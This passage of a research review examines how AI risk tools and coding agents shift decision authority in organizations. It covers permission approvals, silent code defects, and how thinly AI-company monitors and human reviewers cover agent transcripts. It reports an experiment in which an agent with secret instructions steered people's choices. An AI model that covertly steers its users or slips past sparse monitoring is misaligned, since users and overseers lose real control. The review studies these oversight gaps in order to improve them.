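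When officers did not run the assessment, headquarters could not have influenced the case by editing the tool's recommendations. The auditors blamed a lack of oversight, and noted that the office responsible for the assessment had disbanded in January 2017 and had not been replaced. When officers did run the assessment, they still mostly followed it. In the 2022 and 2023 financial years, ICE released about 3 percent of the people the tool recommended detaining. An audit that covered only completed assessments would have missed the offices that hardly used the tool.

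Even before these lapses, ICE expected supervisors to make some of the decisions themselves. Evans and Koulish report that ICE's training materials instructed supervisors to override recommendations that conflicted with local policy on detention and bond. From the start, the tool also left the decision to the supervisor for many people with medium risk ratings. A national designer could therefore have much less influence in one office than in another that used the same software.

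In most of these examples, the client organization takes authority from the designer, but that doesn't necessarily return it to front-line staff. When an Indiana county rewrites its table, a judge who had no part in the work still receives someone else's recommendation. The only clear examples of decisions returning to people who handled cases are the lender's loan officers and the ICE offices that skipped the assessment. A client's power over a vendor also depends on what the vendor lets it see and change. A court can rewrite a table that is printed on one page. SCHUFA's lenders could choose their own cut-offs or stop buying the scores, but they could not adjust the weights, which SCHUFA kept secret. UnitedHealth's position was different because its own subsidiary supplied nH Predict.

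## Who decides when the system is a generative AI agent?

A prediction tool produces one prediction about a case, but a generative AI agent may make dozens of decisions in a single task. The person who assigned the task may see only a few. The work has four parts, and a different person or system can control each one. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent for a program that emails customers whose invoices are overdue.

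| Part of the work | What someone has to decide | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | What to do, and what counts as finished | Whether an invoice is overdue after 30 days or 60 |
| Execution | How to do it | Which files to change and which commands to run |
| Permission | Whether the agent may take a particular action | Whether it may open the customer database |
| Review | Whether to accept the result | Whether the program is ready to email real customers |

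The manager can leave one of these decisions to the agent without noticing. If she doesn't say when an invoice becomes overdue, the agent has to pick a number of days, and she will only find out what it picked if she asks, tests the program or reads the code.

Most of the data on who makes these decisions come from software development, where agents caught on first, and from companies that sell agents.

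### Planning and execution

The largest study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gives about four instructions, and each one sets off around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

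Anthropic had an AI model list the meaningful decisions in each session's transcript, classify each as planning or execution, and attribute it to the user or to Claude, the model that runs the agent. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

Combining these shares into one figure for how much people decide would be misleading. If a session has 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a user with average shares makes 7 of the planning decisions and 8 of the execution decisions, or 30 percent of the total. If the model had grouped the same execution work into 20 larger decisions, the user's share would be 37 percent. Counting decisions also gives them equal weight, so choosing which customers to email counts as much as choosing a file name.

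The planning figure may overstate users' authority. If Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks the first, the transcript shows the user choosing, even though Claude supplied the options. It can't show whether the user had a view before seeing them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that offering the user a choice between approaches was the most common reason Claude Code stopped work on its own, accounting for 35 percent of such stops.

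The low execution figure, however, doesn't necessarily mean that users lost authority they wanted. Many probably don't care which file the agent edits, like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's theory who leaves minor matters to her staff.

Users who knew more about the task delegated more work with each instruction. Anthropic had its model rate each user's expertise at the task. A novice's instruction typically set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. Novices' sessions ended in "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. The link between expertise and success may be partly circular, because the model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well for other reasons could make the user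 look more expert.

Expertise in the subject counted, even when the user could not program. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must apply to reconcile the accounts. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs reached verified success 29 percent of the time, only five percentage points less than people in software jobs. An accountant who can get a working script from an agent has less need to ask a developer for one, so she may decide details that the developer used to decide, as Garicano's model would predict when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. The sessions do not show whether any employer has formally given workers like her that authority.

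The study excludes sessions in which the agent ran without exchanging messages with a user. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity, and people probably make the fewest decisions in them.

### Letting the agent run

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could turn these requests off, and Anthropic found that they did so more often as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

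Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong, an arrangement Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation.

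The data fit that account, but other things could produce the same pattern. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt it. Interruptions would rise once she turned approvals off, even if she paid no more attention than before. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent from the start, while warier users gave up. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without stepping in, but they may have been watching closely or doing something else.

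Users most often interrupted the agent to correct it or supply missing technical information (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 5 percent came because the user had changed the requirements.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The agent's judgement about what is unclear therefore partly determines which decisions reach a person. If it finds nothing unclear in the word "overdue", for example, it won't ask the sales manager what counts as overdue. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

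The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so in most turns little can go wrong unnoticed. But the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### A new default for permissions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

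An approval rate of 97 percent is as ambiguous as a low override rate. Most requests are probably for harmless commands that any careful user would approve. If 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a user who rejects 30 may have caught all 10 or none.

The figure for plans is better evidence that users were exercising judgement, since they rejected nearly two in five. Users see a plan before the agent does the work, when changes are easy to make, whereas permission requests can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day. Some of the rejected plans may have needed only a small change, though, and people who ask to see a plan may be more careful than other users.

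Many users had already stopped checking individual commands. According to Anthropic, 62 percent had at some point bypassed the permission system or turned off approval requests for a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off.

To find out whether users who did see the requests would catch a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study through a research company. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know the study was about their approvals, and approving the command had no real effect. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that checks an agent's actions before they happen.

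The testers rejected 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent. Anthropic reports how often each caught a command that the other missed, so the shares that both caught and both missed can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
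| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

These testers may have been less careful than developers are at work, because a bad command in the test environment could not damage a project they cared about. The experiment also covered only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

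Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits commercially if customers let the agent work longer. Outsiders can't easily repeat its analyses of real sessions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most data on how people use AI, and that the analyses they publish often answer the companies' own questions. It also describes a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of Claude usage.

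From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started by default in "auto mode", in which the classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. Users who had already chosen a different setting kept it, and large organizations on Enterprise plans still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

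In Claude Code's auto mode, a person sees only the exceptions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

For users who had been approving everything, this changes little about who decides, because they had already stopped using their authority. It changes more for the minority who read the requests. They can switch back, and an organization's administrators can choose the default for everyone or turn auto mode off. But an organization that leaves the setting alone accepts Anthropic's judgement about which actions need a person's approval. This upstream shift could happen without managers ever discussing it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes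 to systems a business depends on.

### Reviewing finished work

A developer who no longer approves each action can still reject the finished code, but to do that well she has to notice what is wrong with code she did not write. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in a laboratory with 36 people who could program in Python.

Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a "silent defect", which broke one of the written requirements but passed the check. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

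Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. These participants had the final say over the code, but they left the agent's choice about how the program should behave in place because they did not know it had made one.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slowing down would have helped, because finding and repairing a defect itself takes time.

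A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the effect is real, a reliable agent could be hard to supervise, because people would rarely see the failures that prompt them to look closely.

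Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects, so their results can't show how often faulty code gets past developers at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) looks at real workplaces through interviews with 17 experienced developers. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells coding agents, and 12 of the developers worked there too.

The developers oversaw the agent in four ways. They set limits before giving it a task, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result. The first two happen before the agent has produced anything to reject, so a count of rejected code or refused permissions would not include important decisions such as forbidding the agent to touch the payment system.

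Developers found the agent's code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. In the laboratory study, a participant who relied on the automatic check in that way would have accepted every silent defect. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That can be a sensible use of time, but it gives whoever writes the tests much of the real authority over what counts as acceptable. If the agent also writes the tests, the developer may be checking the agent's work against the agent's own reading of the task.

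Companies can also give part of the review to AI. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That would be an improvement, since all of those bugs had escaped the checks in place at the time, but about two thirds would still have to be found some other way.

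### Inside the AI companies

AI companies use agents heavily to develop their next models. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) review what these companies have disclosed about this practice. They divide the delegation of research into execution, review and decision-making, and conclude that the delegation of decision-making is the least advanced. They work at Apollo Research, an AI safety company that has tested monitoring systems for Anthropic and OpenAI, and they argue for stricter disclosure rules.

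Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. Claude "leads" a task when agents complete most of it from a broad request, while people supervise, correct the agents' course and approve the results. Anthropic also reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. The figure therefore shows that people are rapidly delegating more of the execution, along with the smaller choices it involves, but they still choose the task and can reject the result.

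Pistillo and colleagues split decision-making into setting the direction of research and authorizing major steps, such as releasing a model. People still set the broad direction, and senior staff still authorize the major steps. There are signs of change in how research is directed. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

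Agents may also be getting better at choosing what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. It reports that Claude "matched" the researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. "Matched" could mean that Claude agreed with the researcher or that it did at least as well. The test measured ability, and a company can leave a decision to its researchers even when an agent would make it well.

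Formal approval may not be enough to keep the decision with people. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which each participant worked with an agent that had secret instructions to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. If there were two options and participants would otherwise have split evenly between them, the agent would have changed the decisions of 72 percent of those who preferred the other option. If most participants would have chosen the favoured option anyway, the agent changed fewer decisions.

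AI companies have a strong incentive to remove human steps. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. As agents get faster, the steps that people still handle take up a larger share of a project's total time.

The most striking claim in the Apollo report is that people review less than 0.01 percent of what agents do inside these companies. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer from its published figures that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of internal coding sessions went to a person for review. For Anthropic, they start from a report that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People review about 50 of them, so the share is

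50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001 percent, or half that if the total is 100 million.

These percentages are estimates, and they cover only dedicated safety review, in which staff look for signs that an agent has misbehaved. They exclude checks by engineers who read the code they asked for and researchers who check an agent's results, so they do not show that nearly all of the agents' work now goes unreviewed by people.

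The figures do show how much safety reviewers depend on software to choose their cases. AI further filters and summarizes the transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag, and only about one in 2,000 of those flagged transcripts reaches a person. Reviewers will probably never see anything the monitors miss.

People can also be slow to use their authority after a case reaches them. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies measure such delays. They also suggest that companies plant flawed proposals among those that agents submit for approval, and report how many the people responsible reject. Anthropic's test of permission requests used the same method on much smaller decisions.

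### Outside software

There is little evidence about agents outside software engineering. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its API, the service that lets businesses build Claude into their own products. Software engineering accounted for almost half. Customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and business intelligence each made up no more than a few percent. Because Anthropic sampled actions instead of organizations, work that takes many steps, such as coding, gets extra weight.

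Claude rated how independently the agent seemed to be acting, from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records on request averaged 3.2, while sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7. A high score is therefore weak evidence that much is at stake.

A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions, and only 0.8 percent looked like irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 percent) than in the simplest ones (87 percent). One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

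Anthropic's Economic Index, an earlier report from 2025, suggests that businesses delegate more completely than individuals do. Anthropic found that 77 percent of business uses of the API were automation, in which the user hands over a task instead of working through it with the model, compared with about 50 percent of uses on the Claude.ai website. These figures describe how businesses assign work, and they may still check the results.

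Claude Code, a programming tool, is increasingly used for other work. Anthropic reports that writing and data analysis grew from about 10 percent to 20 percent of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Among users outside software, the fastest-growing groups worked in management, sales and law.

Anthropic sees only what passes through its own service, so it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades involved real money or what a customer's staff did with an agent's output. A refund that an agent issued by itself could look identical in these data to one that a clerk approved before the money went out.

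## Do findings from prediction tools hold for generative AI agents?

Nearly all the field evidence on how AI changes who decides comes from prediction tools, because generative AI agents are newer and most data on them come from software development. Anyone who uses the evidence from prediction tools to forecast the effects of agents in a hospital or a bank is inferring that staff will behave with agents as they did with the tools' scores.

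Deference rates varied widely across studies of prediction tools, so we can't infer a particular rate for generative AI agents from them. Judges in Dane County and Kentucky deferred in about 20 percent of the cases where they would have differed from the tool, while participants in the hiring experiment deferred in about 80 percent of such cases. If anything carries over to agents, it is the reasons people defer, such as lack of time or fear of blame.

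### How an agent differs from a score

A prediction tool answers a question someone has already chosen, while an agent helps frame the question and the options. For example, a clinic manager can use a prediction tool to estimate the chance that a patient will miss an appointment. If she instead asks an agent to reduce missed appointments, it may choose among reminders, overbooking and earlier slots, and show her only the plan it chose.

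A prediction tool usually advises a person who then decides, so a loan waits until the loan officer opens the file. An agent carries out the work itself, even if the manager never looks at what it is doing. Some older systems already worked this way, including Zalando's pricing algorithm, whose prices took effect unless a manager objected.

The loan officer also has one recommendation to accept or reject, whereas an agent's task can involve hundreds of choices. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but a company may never find out whether an agent's market report led it to choose the wrong product. Prediction tools can have a similar problem, because courts and employers don't learn what would have happened to the people they decided against.

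### The case for carrying the findings over

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the strongest case that the older findings apply. It is a position paper that reviews research on automation and reports no new experiment. It starts from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails.

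The causes of this problem are mostly human. People pay less attention when little goes wrong, are influenced by suggestions they see before forming a view, and lose skills they do not use. Replacing a prediction score with an agent removes none of these causes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents add to them, because the user must pursue her own goal, grant permissions, check accuracy and foresee side effects while the agent produces records faster than she can read them.

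They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may get better at producing work that is easy to approve. The risk is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines, by noting that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. But if agents are different enough to make experience with search engines a poor guide, experience with risk scores may be a poor guide too. The reply supports their argument only if every difference between agents and earlier tools makes oversight harder, and some make it easier. A user can question an agent, have it run tests, or have a second model check its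 actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does, whereas a bail judge could not ask the risk tool why it had scored a defendant so highly.

### Advice in words and advice in numbers

An agent's explanations help only if people can use them to tell good advice from bad. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered correctly 60 percent of the time.

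| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations made people more willing to follow correct answers and better at avoiding wrong ones, but people still missed more than half of the errors.

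Other experiments found only the first effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) compared written narratives with a simple AI prediction. The narratives increased reliance whether the prediction was right or wrong, and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that an explanation raised agreement with both correct and incorrect answers. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) let people explore a model's reasoning through a dashboard or a conversation in a loan approval task with 306 participants. Both groups relied on the model too much, and the overreliance was worse when a language model powered the conversation.

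The type of task may explain the disagreement. An LSAT answer follows from the text on the page, so a careful reader can check the argument for it in a way she can't check a prediction that a borrower will default. Presentation also matters. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reduced over-reliance in a task about predicting reoffending by adapting the presentation of a language model's analysis. Zhang's *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (2023), an early study with 118 students, found that a written justification made no significant difference to the weight students gave an answer.

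A conversation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 420 students answer 30 reasoning questions. An AI assistant then argued against the correct answer in which each student had been most confident. Students deferred to the assistant 42 percent of the time after a conversation, but only 17 percent after a one-line message stating the wrong answer. Because the students had already answered correctly, these rates measure deference to bad advice. The experiment does not compare an agent with a score, because the one-line message was not a numerical prediction.

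Jones and colleagues also varied whether students learned the right answer after each question. Among students who conversed with the assistant and received this feedback, 67 percent deferred to it if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 21 percent if it had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff may therefore fail to learn when to doubt an agent if nobody tells them how its earlier work turned out.

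Advice that people find convincing does not always change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants judged AI advisers more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, but their donations did not differ whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody.

In all these experiments, someone else set the question and the AI only advised the participant. The experiments help show whether words influence people more than numbers do, but not what happens when a system acts or makes hundreds of choices. A better way to study that is to derive predictions about agents from the research on prediction tools, then check them against what people do with agents. Four predictions follow from that research: approval will become habitual, defaults will shape outcomes, people will keep the choices they see as consequential,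 and authority will move to those who configure the system.

### Habitual approval

Doctors who see too many drug alerts dismiss them out of habit, while Polish clerks accepted 99 of every 100 profiles. People who oversee AI agents can more easily fall into the habit of approving.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in public software projects. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

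Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. The drop in comments fits both explanations, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date, which is better evidence for habit, because an improved agent should raise everyone's approval at the same time. Even so, reviewers were far from approving everything, as 28 percent of them became less approving and only 42 percent of the latest tenth of reviews ended in approval.

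The evidence is stronger for small, repeated permission requests. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. But experienced Claude Code users also interrupt the agent more often, which habit alone would not explain. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied code review and permission requests separately, so they know little about whether developers who are careless with one are also careless with the other.

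Some users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command but not which files it would affect. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how common either problem is.

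The agent data therefore support the prediction for routine permissions. For finished work, they cannot yet separate habit from well-founded trust.

### Defaults and permission designs

Kentucky's judges set money bail less often once the state recommended against it, and ICE's releases halved when its tool stopped recommending release. The closest test with agents is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

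One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that the user had not requested. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

Participants who decided every action blocked 60 percent of the unrequested ones, compared with 54 percent in the group with the model and 40 percent in the group with rules. The difference between the model and rules groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all requested actions went ahead in every group. Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group, but the results were similar without them.

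How an organization arranges permissions can therefore change what an agent does, even when the agent proposes the same actions. This is an imperfect test of defaults, because participants chose their own rules and the designs differed in several ways at once. Most Claude Code users had at some point bypassed or switched off its permission requests, which suggests that people abandon a default if it interrupts them enough. These data don't show how strong the effect of a default is, but a company could measure it by giving similar teams different defaults and comparing what their agents did.

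### The choices people keep

Virginia's pretrial officers overrode the prediction tool when they could be blamed for a release, and Aghion and Tirole expect a superior to leave minor matters to subordinates. Claude Code users show a similar pattern. They make most planning decisions but few execution decisions, and they reject the agent's plans far more often than its permission requests.

Yan's participants also allowed some actions more often than others. Among those who decided every action, 88 percent allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21 percent allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. The group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so participants still made most of the decisions those rules covered.

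They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. These made up 90 percent of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. When the assistant asked about 56 actions to which participants had earlier said "never," they approved 24. All three groups reported a strong sense of control. Participants might have been stricter with their own accounts, since nothing in the simulation could cost them money or embarrass them.

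*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) also found that people wanted to stay involved. Its 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students, saw an AI's answers to questions about videos. When asked how they would use the AI for a similar task, they chose to check its work in 59 percent of trials, do without it in 29 percent and delegate fully in 12 percent. They became more willing to delegate as the session went on, even after the researchers accounted for how much they trusted the AI. The study measured intentions, and people may check less than they plan to.

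The data support the prediction that people hold on to choices they consider important, but they also show that keeping a choice is not enough to keep real authority over it. People also cannot hold on to choices they don't notice, as happened with the programmers who missed silent defects.

### Who configures the agent

A prediction tool's designers can change thousands of outcomes by moving a threshold, and whoever writes a chatbot's instructions may have similar power. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people chose between two virtual funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30 points. The effect was just as strong when participants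 learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who earned money by steering people had less effect.

Designers also decide what an agent's user can control. Five of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment fell outside the four categories, so they ran automatically regardless of the rules a participant had written.

But the upstream shift could be weaker with agents than with scores. A loan officer can rarely change the bank's threshold, whereas an analyst can often write standing instructions for her own agent. If her employer lets her, the same person configures the system and handles the case. The experiments show that configuration can steer decisions, but they don't show whether authority is moving within organizations. Finding out would require a study of AI agents like Hausman's study of ICE, which compared the agency's decisions just before and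 after it changed its tool.

### When nobody formed a rival decision

Suppose a manager asks an agent to prepare next year's supplier contracts, and it makes 200 choices. She has her own view on 20 of them. The agent's choice matches her view on 15 and differs on five. She changes two of those five and leaves the other three as they are. Her override rate is 1 percent (2 ÷ 200), while her deference rate on the five choices that differed from her view is 60 percent (3 ÷ 5).

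Neither figure covers the other 180 choices. She didn't defer on them, because she had no decision of her own to give up, and she didn't agree with them either. Like users' share of the decisions in Claude Code, the override rate depends on how finely someone divides the work.

Researchers studying a prediction tool can ask similar staff to decide the same case without its recommendation. They could also ask another manager to draft the contracts without the AI agent, but her drafts might be organized so differently that many of the 200 choices would have no counterpart in them.

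The usual laboratory measures run into the same problem. Besides the switch fraction, which is close to the deference rate, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which applies to numbers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer).

Someone who forecasts sales of 100, sees an AI's forecast of 200 and revises their own to 150 has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Researchers can use a related measure to compare advisers. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters gave a company's AI an estimated weight of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a human expert, though the estimate for the expert was imprecise. All these measures require people to give an answer before they see the advice.

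*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) instead measures how closely a person's text resembles the AI's. This measure suits open-ended work, but a person can arrive at similar wording independently. A manager can also copy most of an agent's report but reverse its conclusion.

Organizations would learn more from several narrower counts:

| What to count | How to collect it | What could mislead |
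|---|---|---|
| Important choices that a person saw before they took effect | List them in advance, such as payments or messages to customers, and check the agent's log | Someone may see a choice without considering it |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Put known errors into the agent's work | Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted ones |
| Deference on a sample of choices | Have people record their view before they see the agent's | Recording a view may make them more careful than usual |
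| Work that people stop, undo or redo | Record how often they do it and how quickly | A low count may mean good work or no attention |
| Outcomes that change with a setting | Change it for some teams and not others | Teams may differ in other ways |

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors and recording views in advance. They also suggest tracking whether people spend longer on more complex work and ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. Chiatti and colleagues propose tracking how much of a task people hand over, what they check afterwards and when they take back control. They have not yet tried this.

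For these counts, someone other than the agent has to list the important choices, or the agent's framing will determine what gets measured. The counts also involve watching employees closely. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target. If a company sets a minimum review time, for example, a busy employee can open the agent's work and let the time pass without reading it.

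## Can organizations take back decisions they have given to AI systems?

The managers of the Chinese small-business lender kept control of lending while software decided every application, because they could bring back loan officers when the arrangement stopped suiting them. If they had been unable to do this in practice, they would have had the formal right to take the decision back but little real authority over it.

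### The price of going back

Suppose a bank's lending software makes costlier mistakes than loan officers would. Returning to officers means paying their salaries every year and also rebuilding the team once. The bank gains from withdrawing the software if

yearly cost of the software's extra mistakes > extra yearly cost of staff + (cost of rebuilding the team ÷ years over which the bank spreads it).

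Suppose officers cost 300,000 a year more than the software, and the bank spreads the cost of rebuilding over three years. If rebuilding costs 500,000, the bank should withdraw the software once its extra mistakes cost more than about 467,000 a year. If the experienced officers have left and rebuilding costs 1.2 million, that threshold rises to 700,000. Managers will then tolerate far worse decisions, even though they have the same right to withdraw the software.

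Competition can also make it harder to take decisions back. If rival banks replace officers with software and then cut their prices, this bank may be unable to afford the extra 300,000 a year.

### Losing control without choosing to

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI gets better at choosing investments and suppliers, firms that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind firms that delegate more. They also expect firms and workers to invest less in learning tasks they think will be automated, which would make the AI harder to do without. They add that companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence governments and public opinion in its favour.

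People could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if nobody plans it and each AI system does what its owner asks without seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become "effectively irreversible". They argue that these institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that AI could reduce that dependence.

The argument is a forecast based on incentives, and it depends on AI eventually outperforming people at almost everything firms need. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Until AI is that good, competition can favour firms that keep people involved. The spare-parts chain whose merchants corrected its forecasts, for example, earned more than it would have with full automation. Kulveit and colleagues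 could reply that such advantages will disappear as the software improves.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that people and organizations will remain mostly in charge in a world with advanced AI, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's work. They call this their median expectation and don't give it a probability.

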